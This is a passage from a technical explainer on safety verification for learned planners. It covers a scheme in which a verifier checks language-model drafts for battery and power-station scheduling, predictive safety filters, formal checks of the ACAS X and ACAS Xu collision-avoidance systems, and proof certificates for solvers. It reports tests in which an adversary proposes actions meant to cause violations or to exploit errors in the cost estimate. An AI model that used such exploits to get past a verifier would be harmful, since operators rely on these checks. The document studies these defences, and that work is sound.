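| 4 | 1 kWh | – | – | Breaks the reserve |

The verifier blocks the fourth action. With a 5% tolerance, the limit is 11.55, so the cost test accepts two actions and rejects the third, which is safe but leaves no spare charge for the hour when power costs 4.00.

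Two hours later the source again proposes discharging 1 kWh. That would bring the total to 10.50, above the limit of 7.88, so the solver takes over and recharges the battery. In the last hour the source proposes discharging 2 kWh, which costs nothing and passes. The day costs 11.50 instead of 11.00, and the system has called the solver once instead of four times.

### Why safety doesn't depend on the source

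Every action the system carries out comes from either the draft or the solver, and the same verifier must accept it first. The system therefore never applies an unverified action. This safety proof makes no assumption about who wrote the draft or why.

This approach assumes that the solver can always supply an action that passes the verifier. If a bug made the solver propose something unsafe, the verifier would reject it, but the system would then have no action to take. The solver is therefore part of the trusted base for safety mainly because it must always supply an acceptable action.

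The cost estimate is a neural network, and Zhou and colleagues show why training it to recognise unsafe actions too would undermine the guarantee. Suppose a network predicts the battery's charge to within 0.10 kWh, and the system accepts any action with a predicted charge of at least 2.00 kWh. An action that really leaves 1.95 kWh may get a prediction of 2.03 and pass. Requiring a prediction of at least 2.10 would prevent this only if the error never exceeds 0.10, and developers usually know a network's error only from samples.

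If the network only estimates cost, the same error wastes some money but can't cause a violation. The main reason for separating feasibility from quality is that developers can then retrain the estimate as often as they like without repeating the safety argument.

### How the extra cost adds up

Suppose the cost estimate is exact, and write *V* for it. For an accepted segment that runs from state *s*ᵢ to state *s*ᵢ₊₁, the acceptance test rearranges to

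*g*ᵢ ≤ *V*(*s*ᵢ) − *V*(*s*ᵢ₊₁) + *τ* |*V*(*s*ᵢ)|.

Adding up the segments of a whole day cancels every intermediate *V*, since each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves *V*(*s*₀), the cost of using the solver throughout, plus one allowance for each accepted segment. The solver's own steps add nothing if it continues as *V* assumes. In the battery example, the accepted segments started with remaining costs of 11.00 and 0, so the allowances totalled 0.55, and the actual extra cost was 0.50.

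An inexact estimate loosens the bound. If the estimate can be wrong by up to *ε*, it may be too high at the start of a segment and too low at the end. The tolerance *τ*, a percentage of the starting estimate, then also allows more than it should. Together these errors add at most (2 + *τ*)*ε* to the bound per segment, regardless of the segment's length. With an error of 0.20 and a tolerance of 5%, that is 0.41.

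Each segment has its own allowance, so a 5% tolerance doesn't cap the day's extra cost at 5%. The bound is also relative to the solver's cost, which may not be the lowest possible.

To get a usable value for *ε*, Zhou and colleagues train the network to output a range as well as a central estimate. They then widen the range until it contains the true cost for a chosen share of held-out states. With a target of 90%, the range contained the true cost 90% to 92% of the time. A cautious version of the test uses the unfavourable limit of the range at both ends of the segment.

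The statistical guarantee on cost for this version requires the states encountered in use to resemble those in the calibration data. The calibration states came from runs of the solver, but in use the drafts partly determine which states the system reaches. A source whose drafts steer the system toward unusual states could therefore weaken this guarantee, though not the safety proof.

### What the experiments found

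Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. The first was scheduling a household battery over 24 hours, using real consumption data and a fast solver. The second was a benchmark for energy use in a group of buildings, and the third was unit commitment over 48 steps with a slow solver. They measured the extra cost compared with calling the solver at every step.

Six language models each ran 50 episodes of the battery task without being trained for it. The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

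| Model | Episodes with violations when acting directly | Extra cost when acting directly | Extra cost behind the check | Solver calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42.1% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35.3% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36.2% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | Dominated by violations | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | Dominated by violations | 3.2% | 66.7% |

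With the check in place, none of the six models caused a violation. Four of them had caused none when acting directly either, so the benefit for those four was a lower cost. The 12B model broke a constraint in 98% of episodes when acting directly, yet using its drafts could still save two-thirds of the solver calls. Across the six models, size had almost no correlation with the number of calls saved.

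In a separate run on the battery task, a simple forecast supplied the drafts and the verifier decided which to accept, without the cost test. The plans had no violations but cost 44.5% more than the solver's. Adding the cost test reduced the extra cost to 0.6% and still avoided 60.4% of solver calls. The cautious version reduced the extra cost to 0.02%, which is within sampling noise of zero, but avoided only 37.2% of calls. On the buildings benchmark, the standard version avoided 81% of calls at an extra cost of 1.6%, and the cautious version avoided 57.5% at an extra cost of 1.0%.

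When a drafting network trained on one season was tested on 18 days from another part of the year, its accepted plans cost less than the solver's on 15 of them. A lower cost is possible because the solver replans at every step and applies only the first action of each plan.

The harshest test of the safety proof was an adversary that knew the verifier, the cost estimate, the dynamics and the solver, and replanned at every step to cause violations. Without the verifier, it broke a constraint in every episode of the battery and unit-commitment tasks. With the verifier, it caused no violations, but the system had to call the solver at every step, so an attacker can eliminate the speed advantage.

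Adversaries that proposed feasible but expensive actions caused no violations, but the strongest one used up the nominal cost budget on unit commitment. The test relies on estimated costs, so an adversary can look for states where the estimate is wrong. This makes the claim that extra cost stays within a budget for any source of actions weaker than the claim about safety.

Avoiding solver calls is especially useful in unit commitment because the solver is slow. In the runs with Qwen3-8B, the solver took an average of 11.4 seconds per decision, the language model 0.23 seconds and the verifier less than a thousandth of a second. Over 50 episodes, the mean speed-up per episode was 2.96-fold, and the schedules cost an average of 2.1% more than the solver's. A few very fast episodes can raise the mean speed-up, and total running time fell by a factor of only 2.02. In the worst episode, the schedule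 cost 15.5% more than the solver's.

The language model also had only a modest advantage over a much simpler rule, which leaves the current set of stations running. In the headline comparison, the model had a looser tolerance than the rule, 15% against 4%. With both at 4%, total time fell 1.85-fold with the model and 1.79-fold with the rule. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the accept-or-defer design, and a language model adds a little more.

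### Zero violations and the verifier's own model

The verifier predicts an action's effects by simulating it, and the experiments were also simulated. In the main runs, the verifier was exact because its predictions used the same dynamics that determined the outcomes and the violation count. Given the proof, the count had to be zero unless the code had a bug. The result is useful evidence that the software does what the proof describes, but it doesn't show whether a real battery or grid behaves like the simulation.

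Zhou and colleagues tested one kind of verifier error by adding random noise to the verifier's predictions on the battery task, up to 20% of the range of possible states. No violations occurred, but the share of solver calls saved fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. Random noise is a mild test because its errors change direction from step to step, whereas a wrong model errs the same way every time. The adversary with full knowledge was tested only against the exact verifier, so no experiment combined an adversary with a faulty verifier.

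A common battery model has this kind of systematic error. Power-system planners often assume that a battery charges and discharges with constant efficiency and constant power limits. Gonzalez-Castellanos, Pozo and Bischi (2019), in *Non-ideal Linear Operation Model for Li-ion Batteries*, compared this ideal model with a more detailed one on a simulated grid. The ideal model's schedule exceeded the detailed model's power limits at peak charge and discharge. When they replayed the schedule with power capped at those limits, the stored energy fell below zero at times, which meant the schedule included sales of energy that the battery didn't have. The total deviation was 12.2% of the energy scheduled for storage.

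A verifier built on the ideal model would have found no violations in that schedule. Comparing costs would not have revealed the problem either, since the two models' totals differed by about 0.01%. In the detailed model, discharge efficiency can drop by up to a third at low charge and high current. A hospital using its last 2 kWh in a power cut would be in that low-charge range, where the ideal model is least reliable.

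Grid operators usually schedule power stations with DC optimal power flow, a simplified linear model that leaves out transmission losses, reactive power and variations in voltage. Baker's *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) shows that no solution of this model satisfies the full equations of an alternating-current grid, even after an adjustment for losses. A verifier that uses the simplified model could therefore accept schedules that the grid cannot deliver exactly as written.

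Operators know this and correct the schedules before using them. Johnson and Shin's 2026 preprint, *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimates the smallest correction that would work. On average, it changes the output of generators with 15.6% of total capacity and leaves the schedule 1.10% more expensive than one computed with the full equations. Because the correction is made after the check, the corrected schedule must also be checked.

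The solver and verifier may use the same model, so closer agreement between them wouldn't reveal errors in it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that protective layers use partly independent evidence, and another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), warns that small tracking errors don't prove a model valid. Replaying the scheduling method's accepted plans on a more detailed simulator, or on equipment, and counting the violations would be a more informative test.

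Even with a perfect model, the constraints must cover the requirements that matter. The unit-commitment prompt required the language model to keep enough capacity running to meet demand at each step. If a verifier checked only that, it would pass a schedule with no spare capacity, and a single station failure could then cut off customers. Minimising cost favours such schedules, because spare capacity costs money.

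### When no repair exists

The safety proof assumes that a feasible action exists in every state the system can reach. This is hard to guarantee in unit commitment, because decisions have consequences hours later. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a poor choice of which stations to run can leave no feasible way to meet demand, because capacity is too low, stations cannot change their output fast enough, or lines are congested.

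Suppose station A can supply 100 megawatts (MW) and station B 60 MW, and B must stay off for at least four hours after stopping. Demand is 90 MW from 2 pm and rises to 130 MW at 5 pm. The draft schedule shuts B down at 2 pm. The verifier simulates four hourly actions and finds that supply falls short at 5 pm, so it removes the fourth action and approves the first three, including the shutdown. At 5 pm, the solver has no feasible answer because A can't supply 130 MW alone and B can't restart until 6 pm.

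The verifier itself has to reject the shutdown at 2 pm, so it must look ahead for dead ends, as a shield does. The cost test might also reject this prefix, since the estimated cost of continuing from a dead end should be very high, but relying on that test would make safety depend on the learned estimate, which the design is supposed to avoid.

Letting the solver disconnect customers, with a very high penalty for doing so, also ensures that it always has an answer. Johnson and Shin do this in their calculations, where it is a sensible way to measure how much adjustment a schedule needs. In a live system, it would replace the duty to meet demand with a penalty for failing to meet it, so a "repair" might cut off power to the hospital.

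### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* deals with dead ends by always keeping an escape plan. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a version in which a learning program suggests one action at a time. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins with an action as close as possible to the suggested one, obeys every constraint and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. It then applies the first action of that sequence, so, like a barrier-function filter, it leaves an acceptable suggestion unchanged.

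At the next step, the filter searches for a new escape plan. If it can't find one, it follows the rest of the old plan, which was built to end in the safe set. The method therefore doesn't require a repair to exist in every state, but it does need an escape plan at the start and a model good enough for that plan to work. In the power-station example, such a filter would block the shutdown of B at 2 pm, because no plan that begins that way can meet demand at 5 pm.

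Shields and many barrier functions need a description of the safe states in advance. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a predictive filter defines them implicitly: a state is safe if the filter can find an escape plan from it. The safe set where the plan ends can be small and simple, because planning ahead extends the region from which the system can reach it.

To allow for model error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints on the escape plan, and tighten them further for later steps, where errors have had longer to build up. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The limits were 2% tighter one step ahead and about 38% tighter at the end of a 20-step plan. The pendulum reached upright after eight attempts and broke no constraints, whereas the same learning program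 did break them without the filter. They chose the amount of tightening by simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how to set it for a plant whose errors nobody has measured.

If the errors are larger than expected, the filter may find no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The original constraints may still be violated during this recovery.

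The filter's other drawback is that it solves an optimisation problem to approve or correct each action, so the delay that the scheduling method was designed to avoid remains. It also leaves the quality of the plan to the learning program, and would pass a safe but expensive action unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues note that a safety filter can serve as the verifier or the fallback in their design. The verifier could require an escape plan from the end of each accepted prefix, so it would search once for several actions instead of once for each. Model predictive shielding would take less computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes it as simulating a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. For the two power stations, the backup policy could be to restart every stopped station as soon as the rules allow. Simulating it after the proposed shutdown would show B returning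 at 6 pm, an hour too late, so the verifier would reject the shutdown while B was still running.

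## Aircraft collision advisories tested against proven safe regions

A verifier that checks plans as they arrive must work quickly. The check can be slower in aircraft collision avoidance, because the optimiser produces a table of advisories before take-off, and engineers can study the table for as long as they like.

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a successor, ACAS X, to cope with busier skies and unmanned aircraft. The airliner version gives only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions ("near collisions"), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

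### How ACAS X computes its advice

The designers of TCAS reasoned from the geometry of flight paths, whereas ACAS X starts from a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A state includes the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed and height, their rates of climb and the advisory already in force. Its designers also score events. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes a large negative score for a near collision and a small negative one for issuing an advisory. The design must also discourage reversals, in which the advice switches from "climb" to "descend" or back, because they can confuse a pilot under stress.

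Dynamic programming then fills in the table. It first scores the states in which the aircraft are passing each other, then works back step by step to the start of the encounter, finding the action with the best expected score in each state. In flight, the software interpolates between the nearest entries, adjusts the scores for factors such as closeness to the ground, and issues the advisory with the highest score.

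A table entry can be optimal and still break a geometric safety rule. In an invented example, the penalty is 100,000 points for a near collision and 100 for an alert. If the system stays silent for the next second, the chance of a near collision is 5 in 10,000. If it alerts the pilot now, the chance is 2 in 10,000. The expected penalty is 50 for silence and 100 + 20 = 120 for an alert, so silence is the optimal entry. Under a geometric rule, however, silence is unsafe if any movement open to the pilot during that second, however unlikely, could make a near collision unavoidable.

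In general, the table favours an alert only if

*p*(silence) − *p*(alert) > cost of an alert ÷ cost of a near collision,

where *p* is the chance of a near collision. Raising the cost of a near collision lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero, just as no fixed penalty protected the battery's reserve at every price. The cost of an alert is there for good reason, since pilots wouldn't accept a system that interrupted them all the time.

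### A proven region for each advisory

No advice can prevent every near collision, because two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close to manoeuvre. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked out the positions and speeds for which each advisory is safe. The group included André Platzer, who developed the logic they used, and engineers from Johns Hopkins University. The FAA paid for the work as part of the development of ACAS X.

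In the analysis, the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft keeps a straight horizontal course and changes only its vertical speed. The system knows all positions and speeds exactly. Under these assumptions, every encounter can be described in two dimensions, horizontal distance and height.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The lowest path that complies with it accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity until it reaches that speed and then continues at that speed. Write ℓ(*t*) for the height this path has gained on the intruder after *t* seconds, *h* for the intruder's present height above the pilot's aircraft, *r* for the horizontal distance in feet and *v* for the closing speed. The advisory is safe if, at every time *t*,

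|*r* − *vt*| > 500 or *h* < ℓ(*t*) − 100.

Whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder must be more than 100 feet below the lowest path. No position above that path counts as safe, because the pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires.

The safe region depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the pilot. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height and closing head-on at 800 feet per second. If the pilot reacts to the advisory at once, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and may accelerate downward at a third of gravity during that time, gaining 100 feet takes about 17 seconds, and the minimum distance rises to about 14,100 feet.

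To prove that these regions work, Jeannin and colleagues wrote a *hybrid model*, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. It repeats three steps any number of times:

1. The system keeps its current advisory or picks any new one whose safe region contains the intruder.
2. The pilot picks any vertical acceleration that complies.
3. Both aircraft move according to the equations of motion.

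According to the theorem, an encounter that starts in a safe region never leads to a near collision. The theorem applies to every system that chooses advisories in this way, so its proof doesn't depend on the table and remains valid when the table is revised.

The inequality above refers to every future moment, which makes it convenient for the proof but slow to test billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also derived the region's boundary by hand as a set of parabolas and straight lines, and proved the two descriptions equivalent. The 2026 preprint *Refactoring-as-Propositions* uses this case to show how a safety proof for one description can carry over to the other.

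The trusted base includes KeYmaera X, which checks the proofs, and Mathematica, the commercial software that handles their arithmetic. It also includes the code that compares the regions with the table.

### Checking 648 billion grid points

The 2015 comparison covered version 13 of the ACAS X table. Multiplying 698,819 combinations of distance, closing speed and angle by 928,125 combinations of heights, vertical speeds and previous advisories gives 648,591,384,375 grid points. Each point needed only a short calculation because the proof had already accounted for all future movements.

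A grid point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety test and some other advisory would have passed. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, Jeannin and colleagues found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of the total. With no delay the share was 2.4%.

The remaining 97.7% included states in which no advisory passes the test, so not all of them were safe. A fuller account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counts such states separately for the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory in force. In a typical run with no pilot delay, the table's choice failed in 15.43 billion states (about 8%) where another advisory would have passed. No advisory passed in another 10.42 billion (about 5%).

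In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and the aircraft are closing at 180 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft rises above the intruder before they meet, and they pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass 67 feet apart.

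Jeannin and colleagues traced this advice largely to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the ACAS X developers began improving. The developers had also found a very similar case by simulation, so the fault could be discovered without the proof-based check. The agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the fault was real.

Many other counterexamples were harmless, because the safe regions are sound but not complete, so an advisory outside its region may still be safe. Jeannin and colleagues turned many counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, and the system often resolved them by issuing a second advisory.

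The comparison also left the states between grid points unchecked. Suppose that at one grid point "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 6, and at the next the scores for "climb" and "descend" are swapped. Halfway between them, interpolation gives "climb" and "descend" 5 each, so "level off" has the highest score, 6, although it isn't the best choice at either grid point. If levelling off is unsafe there, checking only the two grid points would miss the error. The 2016 paper therefore describes the comparison as a thorough test and not as a verification of the table.

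### When a later advisory can still rescue the encounter

The developers objected that the test was too strict. ACAS X often begins with silence or a mild advisory and issues a stronger one only if the danger grows. The first advisory may be unsafe if the pilot follows it forever, but pilots are not meant to do that.

Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. Suppose the second advisory takes effect after 7 seconds. The test calculates the lowest and highest positions a compliant pilot could have reached by then. It then checks the strongest climb from the lowest position and the strongest descent from the highest. The first advisory is safeable if it causes no near collision during the 7 seconds and at least one of these follow-ups works. A shield similarly searches for states from which the system can still stay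 safe.

Repeating the comparison with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the combination.

In one of the remaining cases, the two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, closing at only 90 feet per second. Both are descending, and the table's advisory is to keep descending. If that does not keep them apart, the strongest advisory available is a descent at 2,500 feet per minute, which is too little faster than the 2,000 at which the pilot's aircraft is already descending. By then it is also too late to climb. A "do not descend" advisory would have been safeable at the start.

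A table can have fewer safeable counterexamples without being safer. With one setting for acceleration, increasing the pilot's delay from 0 to 1 second cut the safeable counterexamples from 353.2 million to 138.6 million, but raised the number of states in which no advisory passed from 11.03 billion to 11.54 billion. A slower pilot has fewer ways to avoid a collision, and a state in which no advisory passes can't be a safeable counterexample. Anyone comparing two versions of the table would need both numbers.

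The safeable test is also incomplete, because it fixes the second advisory in advance, whereas the real system chooses it later, based on how the encounter has developed. Jeannin and colleagues also hadn't proved that a safeable follow-up always exists.

Engineers can use the comparison on the ground to find entries to examine, but it doesn't stop an aircraft from issuing a bad advisory. The 2015 paper proposes three ways to build the safe regions into the system. The designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive score when they compute the table, or they could lower the scores of those advisories in flight. Both methods are soft constraints, and somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be. The third option is a separate component that checks the final advisory and replaces it if it fails. This gives the strongest guarantee, provided the encounter fits the model. It would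 still need a rule for what to do, including whether to stay silent, when no advisory passes.

### Criteria for coordinated manoeuvres

The safe regions above assume that the intruder keeps flying straight. If the intruder has its own collision-avoidance system, both pilots may manoeuvre at once, and two manoeuvres that would each avoid a collision alone can together leave the aircraft on a collision course.

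Anthony Narkawicz and César Muñoz at NASA developed mathematical criteria for manoeuvres. An aircraft may use any algorithm to choose its manoeuvre, as long as the manoeuvre satisfies the relevant criterion. Machine-checked proofs show that such a manoeuvre works whether one aircraft makes it alone or both aircraft manoeuvre using different algorithms. Muñoz had earlier worked with Gilles Dowek and Víctor Carreño on a provably safe coordinated strategy. Jeannin and colleagues group that strategy with hypothetical systems designed to be safe from the start, in contrast to an industrial product like ACAS X.

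A simplified horizontal case shows how coordination can work without any messages. Each aircraft measures the other's relative position **s** and relative velocity **w**. Seen from the other cockpit, both arrows point the opposite way. The cross product of the two is the same from either side, since

(−**s**) × (−**w**) = **s** × **w**.

Both aircraft can therefore use its sign to settle on which side they will pass.

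Let *m* be a miss score that depends linearly on the relative velocity. A score of at least 0 guarantees that the aircraft miss each other on the agreed side, so the score is negative whenever they are on course for a conflict. Suppose it is now −2. The criterion requires each aircraft to choose a turn that would by itself bring the score to at least 0, so each turn must add at least 2. If both aircraft turn at the same moment, their contributions add up because *m* is linear, and the score is at least 2.

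The criterion works as a verifier for each aircraft's planner, whether that is a table, a neural network or a pilot's judgement. The simplified version assumes that aircraft turn instantly and then fly straight. When they meet almost exactly head-on, the cross product is close to zero, so small measurement errors could give the two aircraft opposite signs.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the safe-region proofs to an intruder that makes its own decisions rather than following a criterion, and that may interfere, perhaps out of confusion. It models the encounter as a game between the two pilots.

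### Simulation and adaptive stress testing

Simulations can include what the proofs leave out, such as faulty sensors, turns and several intruders. Engineers draw encounters from statistical models of air traffic or from recorded flights and count the near collisions. Jeannin and colleagues point out that even many simulations cover only a finite set of cases. If a fault shows up in one encounter in a million, a million random simulations still have a 37% chance of missing it.

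*Adaptive stress testing* replaces random sampling with a search. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the simulated environment and tries to cause a near collision. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the agent for ACAS X chooses seeds for the random-number generators in the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. It doesn't need information about how the simulator works internally.

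The agent receives an infinite penalty if a run ends without a near collision. Each step also adds the logarithm of its probability to the reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to a near collision has the highest reward. For example, a path that needs three events with a 1 in 10 chance each has a higher reward than one that needs a single event with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

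*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the ACAS X validation team applied the method to FAA prototypes in encounters with two and three aircraft. The safe-region proofs did not cover three-aircraft encounters. A differential version of the method compared ACAS X with TCAS, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to replace one with the other. The team reported its findings to the developers.

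| Method | What it covered | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safe regions | All positions and speeds in a model of two aircraft, for unlimited time | Turns, sensor errors, further aircraft |
| Exhaustive comparison | 648,591,384,375 grid points of one table | Advice between grid points, adjustments made in flight |
| Simulation | Large samples of modelled and recorded encounters | Rare failures outside the sample |
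| Adaptive stress testing | Likely near collisions with two or three aircraft | Failures that the search doesn't reach |

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist, and its ranking of failures by likelihood is only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator makes slow reactions rarer than they really are, the search will rank failures that depend on them too low. The exhaustive comparison avoids this problem because it ignores probability, but for the same reason it can't show which of its billions of counterexamples will ever occur in flight.

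### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises on horizontal turns. Its table was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the resulting 45 small networks, which compress the table by a factor of 1,000. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 neurons and selects a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

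A computer can check a table's entries one by one, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, and its answer for one combination doesn't determine its answer for a nearby one. Most of the networks' neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each of these neurons is either on or off, and for any fixed on-off pattern the whole network is a linear formula. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one.

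In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that made the problem manageable. Reluplex extends a standard method for linear problems and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Many later tools first calculate bounds on each neuron's input. If a neuron receives *x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 2 and 3 and *y* between 0 and 1, its input is always at least 1. The neuron is therefore always on, and the verifier can skip the case where it is off.

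The original study tested ten properties, for instance that the network must order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, making 186 problems that have since become a standard benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per problem. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists many problems that took between about 1 and 30 seconds, including some where the property was false. Some of these problems are now so easy that another benchmark in the 2026 contest uses older networks, including ACAS Xu's, rewritten into equivalent ones that are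 harder to verify.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how common violations are. The preprint *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates one of the properties.

### Can the network verifiers be trusted?

These verifiers are large programs, and they can wrongly report either that a property holds or that it fails. A tool that claims a property is false supplies a certificate, which is an input that violates the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. The competition doesn't require a comparable certificate when a tool claims that a property holds.

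The contest's organisers use several defences against wrong answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. One benchmark contains 100 problems built from logic puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable. Another hides violations that ordinary search methods struggle to find, so any tool that reports those properties as proven is clearly wrong. Planting known defects is also useful for testing other kinds of checker.

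Because computers round numbers, earlier contests accepted a counterexample as a certificate even if it missed the exact conditions by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "violation" that existed only within the margin. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly, and its output must too if it is to count against a tool that claims a proof.

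Rounding also affects the proofs, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, whereas the network in an aircraft runs on rounded ones. The two can give different answers very close to a boundary, and the organisers acknowledge that their new rule doesn't remove this problem.

### From a correct answer to a safe flight

A network can satisfy all ten properties and still fail to prevent a collision, because the properties only constrain individual outputs. During a flight the network produces a long sequence of outputs, and each one changes the situation for the next.

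Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined the two levels. They used Reluplex and a similar tool to bound the advice a network could give in each region of states, then calculated every way an encounter could unfold. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those bounds. One remedy was to reduce the penalty for an alert, the same quantity that made silence optimal in the invented example above.

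Bak and Tran examined the early ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from near collisions. Their method divides all near collisions into small groups of states and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only those earlier states in which the network would have given the required command, and repeats the process. If no earlier states remain, that near collision can't happen. If the process reaches a point more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system first becomes active, the method has found a complete path from there to a near collision.

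To make this feasible, they rounded the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid and calculated the network's inputs from the rounded values, so the method only had to run the network, not analyse its neurons. They then refined the grid until they found near collisions in the original, unrounded system. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. Additional sources of error would be unlikely to make the system safer. They could prove the rounded system safe only under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The result concerns an early prototype, so it doesn't show that later versions fail, but it does show that the verified properties had guaranteed little.

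*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) connects network verification with safe regions. The method starts with a proven rule for which actions are safe, like the one in the hybrid model of ACAS X. In every state that the proof covers, the network must choose an action that the rule permits. If a verifier confirms this for all inputs, the original guarantee applies to the network for flights of any length. The verifier checks whole regions of inputs, so it leaves no gaps between grid points.

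Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the boundaries of the safe regions contain parabolas. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curves with straight lines and use exact reasoning wherever the approximation leaves a possible violation. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, they proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others the networks were unsafe, and the method listed every region where they fail.

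Research networks can differ considerably from certified equipment. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), for example, uses networks based on open-source software whose logic is only loosely modelled on ACAS X. Still, a complete list of failures is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample. Teuber and colleagues suggest using the list to retrain the network or to build a fallback controller for states where the network is unreliable.

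## Solver answers accepted only with a checked proof

Neural-network verifiers have to give evidence when they report a violation, but not when they report having proved that there is none. Logic solvers have the same imbalance, but their developers have done more to correct it.

A *SAT solver* takes conditions on true-or-false variables and searches for values that meet all the conditions. It returns "satisfiable" and the values if it finds them, or "unsatisfiable" if none exist. Safety and security engineers usually want "unsatisfiable", because they tend to claim that something cannot happen, such as an input crashing the program or an attacker reaching the key.

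### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

Suppose a schedule for power stations A and B must meet four conditions:

1. A runs or B runs.
2. A runs or B is off.
3. A is off or B runs.
4. A is off or B is off.

Each condition is a *clause*, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Without clause 4, running both stations works, and a reader can confirm this by checking each remaining clause once. With all four clauses, no option works, because switching both stations off breaks clause 1, running only B breaks clause 2, running only A breaks clause 3, and running both breaks clause 4.

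With two stations, there are only four combinations to try. With hundreds of yes-or-no choices, as with the neurons of a collision-avoidance network, a solver has to rule out most combinations by reasoning. A mistake in that reasoning would not show in the one-word answer.

To show that a solution is optimal, one must show that it works, which is easy to check, and that no better solution exists, which isn't. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026), a preprint, illustrates this with circuits for one step of the AES cipher. The smallest known circuit has shrunk from 108 gates to 88 since 2001. Anyone can run a circuit to confirm that it works, but nobody has published a lower limit for this step on the measure that the records use, so 88 could be the best possible or far from it.

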